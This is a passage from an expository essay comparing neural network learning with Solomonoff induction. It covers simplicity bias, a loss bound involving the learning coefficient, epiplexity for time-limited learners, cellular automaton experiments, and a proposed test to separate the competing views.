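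A function with a 30-bit description was therefore about a thousand times as likely as one with a 40-bit description. This didn't depend much on how the experimenters drew the random weights, and other measures of complexity gave similar results. Mingard and colleagues saw a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff induction, because every function is possible but simpler ones are exponentially more likely.

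Sterkenburg accepts that the finding is interesting but thinks the comparison with Solomonoff adds nothing to it, because any predictor favours simplicity under some code, and here the code happens to resemble a popular compressor. He would rather ask which data suit this bias. It differs from Solomonoff's on the first million binary digits of π. A short program prints them, so M predicts nearly all of them, but a Lempel–Ziv compressor finds hardly any useful repeats, so a prior based on its compressed lengths treats them as noise.

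Mingard and colleagues used Lempel–Ziv complexity only as a stand-in for description length, which nobody can compute. The digits of π are also an unfair test of random weights, because a network can learn patterns in training that it would almost never compute by chance. But anyone who makes this second argument gives up the claim that a network's bias before training is universal, and the case that trained networks approximate Solomonoff induction then depends on what training adds.

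#### The Solomonoff prior contains the network's prior

*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* makes part of the relationship precise by describing a machine that reads coin flips, uses some to choose a model's weights at random, and uses the rest to print data with the model's probabilities. The machine starts with a rough choice of weights and adds precision as it prints more, so one fixed program works for any amount of data. The probability that it prints a given string is within a factor of about 5.2 of the string's average probability under the model over all settings of the weights.

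This machine is one of the hypotheses in M. By dominance, M's total log loss is at most that of the Bayesian average over weights, plus a constant that mainly covers the length of the machine's description. If the data are independent samples from one source, and some technical conditions hold, then M's loss on n samples is at most about

(the loss of the best weights) + λ log₂ n + a constant.

The number λ, called the learning coefficient, measures how precisely the weights have to be set. In simple models it is half the number of weights, which agrees with Hutter's rule of ½ log₂ n bits for each constant in a physical theory. In neural networks λ can be much smaller, because many settings of the weights often give almost the same predictions, so a random choice is more likely to land near a good one. For a network with a million weights that learns from a million samples, the second term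 would be about 10 million bits if λ were 500,000, but about 100,000 bits if λ were 5,000. A network with a huge number of weights can therefore still be a fairly simple hypothesis.

The theorem shows that M predicts nearly as well as this kind of Bayesian learner, or better. To call the learner an approximation to M, we would need to show that the learner predicts nearly as well as M. The theorem also concerns an average over all settings of the weights, whereas ordinary training adjusts one setting step by step.

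### What can a limited learner extract?

Finzi and colleagues study the information in data from the point of view of a learner with limited computing time. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, they take the one that minimises

(the length of the program) + (its expected log loss on the data).

The data's epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", is the length of the program, and its time-bounded entropy is the remaining loss. Coin flips have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a tiny program that always gives probability one half does as well as any other. The output of a cryptographically secure pseudorandom generator looks like coin flips to a learner with limited computing time, although M would eventually predict it.

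Finzi and colleagues estimate both quantities by training networks and coding them in the ways described above. Text had more epiplexity than chess games, and small colour photographs had the least. More than 99 percent of the information in the photographs was unpredictable detail in the pixels. The high epiplexity of text may help explain why networks trained on it are useful for so many other tasks, though they stress that a network can learn a lot of structure that is irrelevant to a given task.

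The order of the data also affects what a network learns. Some networks read the moves of a chess game and then the final position, while others read the position first and had to infer the moves from it. The second group had higher losses but learned more structure, and later did better at judging which side was ahead. M's total loss would be nearly the same in either order, because a short program can convert one order into the other.

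A limited learner may even need a longer program than the one that produced the data. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on a simpler relative of the Game of Life whose cells form a single row. A learner with enough time can apply the rule repeatedly. One with less time does better by learning about the moving shapes the rule produces and what happens when they collide, although these take far more bits to describe than the rule. In their experiment, the estimated epiplexity rose with computing power, then fell abruptly when a network that worked through the intermediate steps became the better predictor.

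### An experiment that could separate the two views

The best reply to Sterkenburg gives up the claim that networks share M's guarantee. A defender can argue instead that a large network trained on varied data behaves like a mixture of a very wide range of fast programs, and that the range grows with computing power. To avoid his objection that any predictor approximates M on some machine, the defender has to name the programming language before seeing the results. The defender can then make testable predictions. For example, patterns with equally short and equally fast programs should be about equally easy to learn, whether or not an ordinary compressor can shorten them.

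Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict, from a random row of 64 cells, the row 48 steps later. The networks soon predicted perfectly with rule 15, improved slowly with rule 54, and made no progress with rule 30. These are three of the 256 rules of the simplest kind, so naming one takes eight bits, and a program that applies any of them is short. The correct program is therefore almost the same length for all three, and it takes about 3,000 cell updates per predicted row. M would learn each rule after a similar, small number of errors, and a prior that penalises running time would also treat them almost alike.

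Finzi and colleagues describe rule 30's output as intractable to predict with limited computation. But someone who knew the family of rules could try all 256 on one example with fewer than a million cell updates. The failure therefore reflects the networks and their training, not a limit on every fast learner. This supports Sterkenburg's view that networks have particular biases that we should study directly.

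The defender can answer that a transformer performs a fixed number of calculation steps for each prediction, too few to apply the rule 48 times. In the experiment with rule 54, a network that could write out the intermediate rows seemed to find the short solution once it had enough computing power. But the task's setup made it natural to work through the steps, which gave the network part of the answer.

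A fuller experiment would fix a programming language and a training method, draw many short programs at random, and measure the network's excess loss on each program's output. It should leave out patterns that no known fast method can learn, since failing on those wouldn't distinguish the two views. If the loss depends mainly on the programs' length and running time, and the remaining failures disappear as networks get more computing power, the networks are approximating a time-limited universal prior in a meaningful sense. If Lempel–Ziv length predicts the failures better than program length does, and larger networks keep failing on the same short, fast programs, Sterkenburg's description is more accurate.
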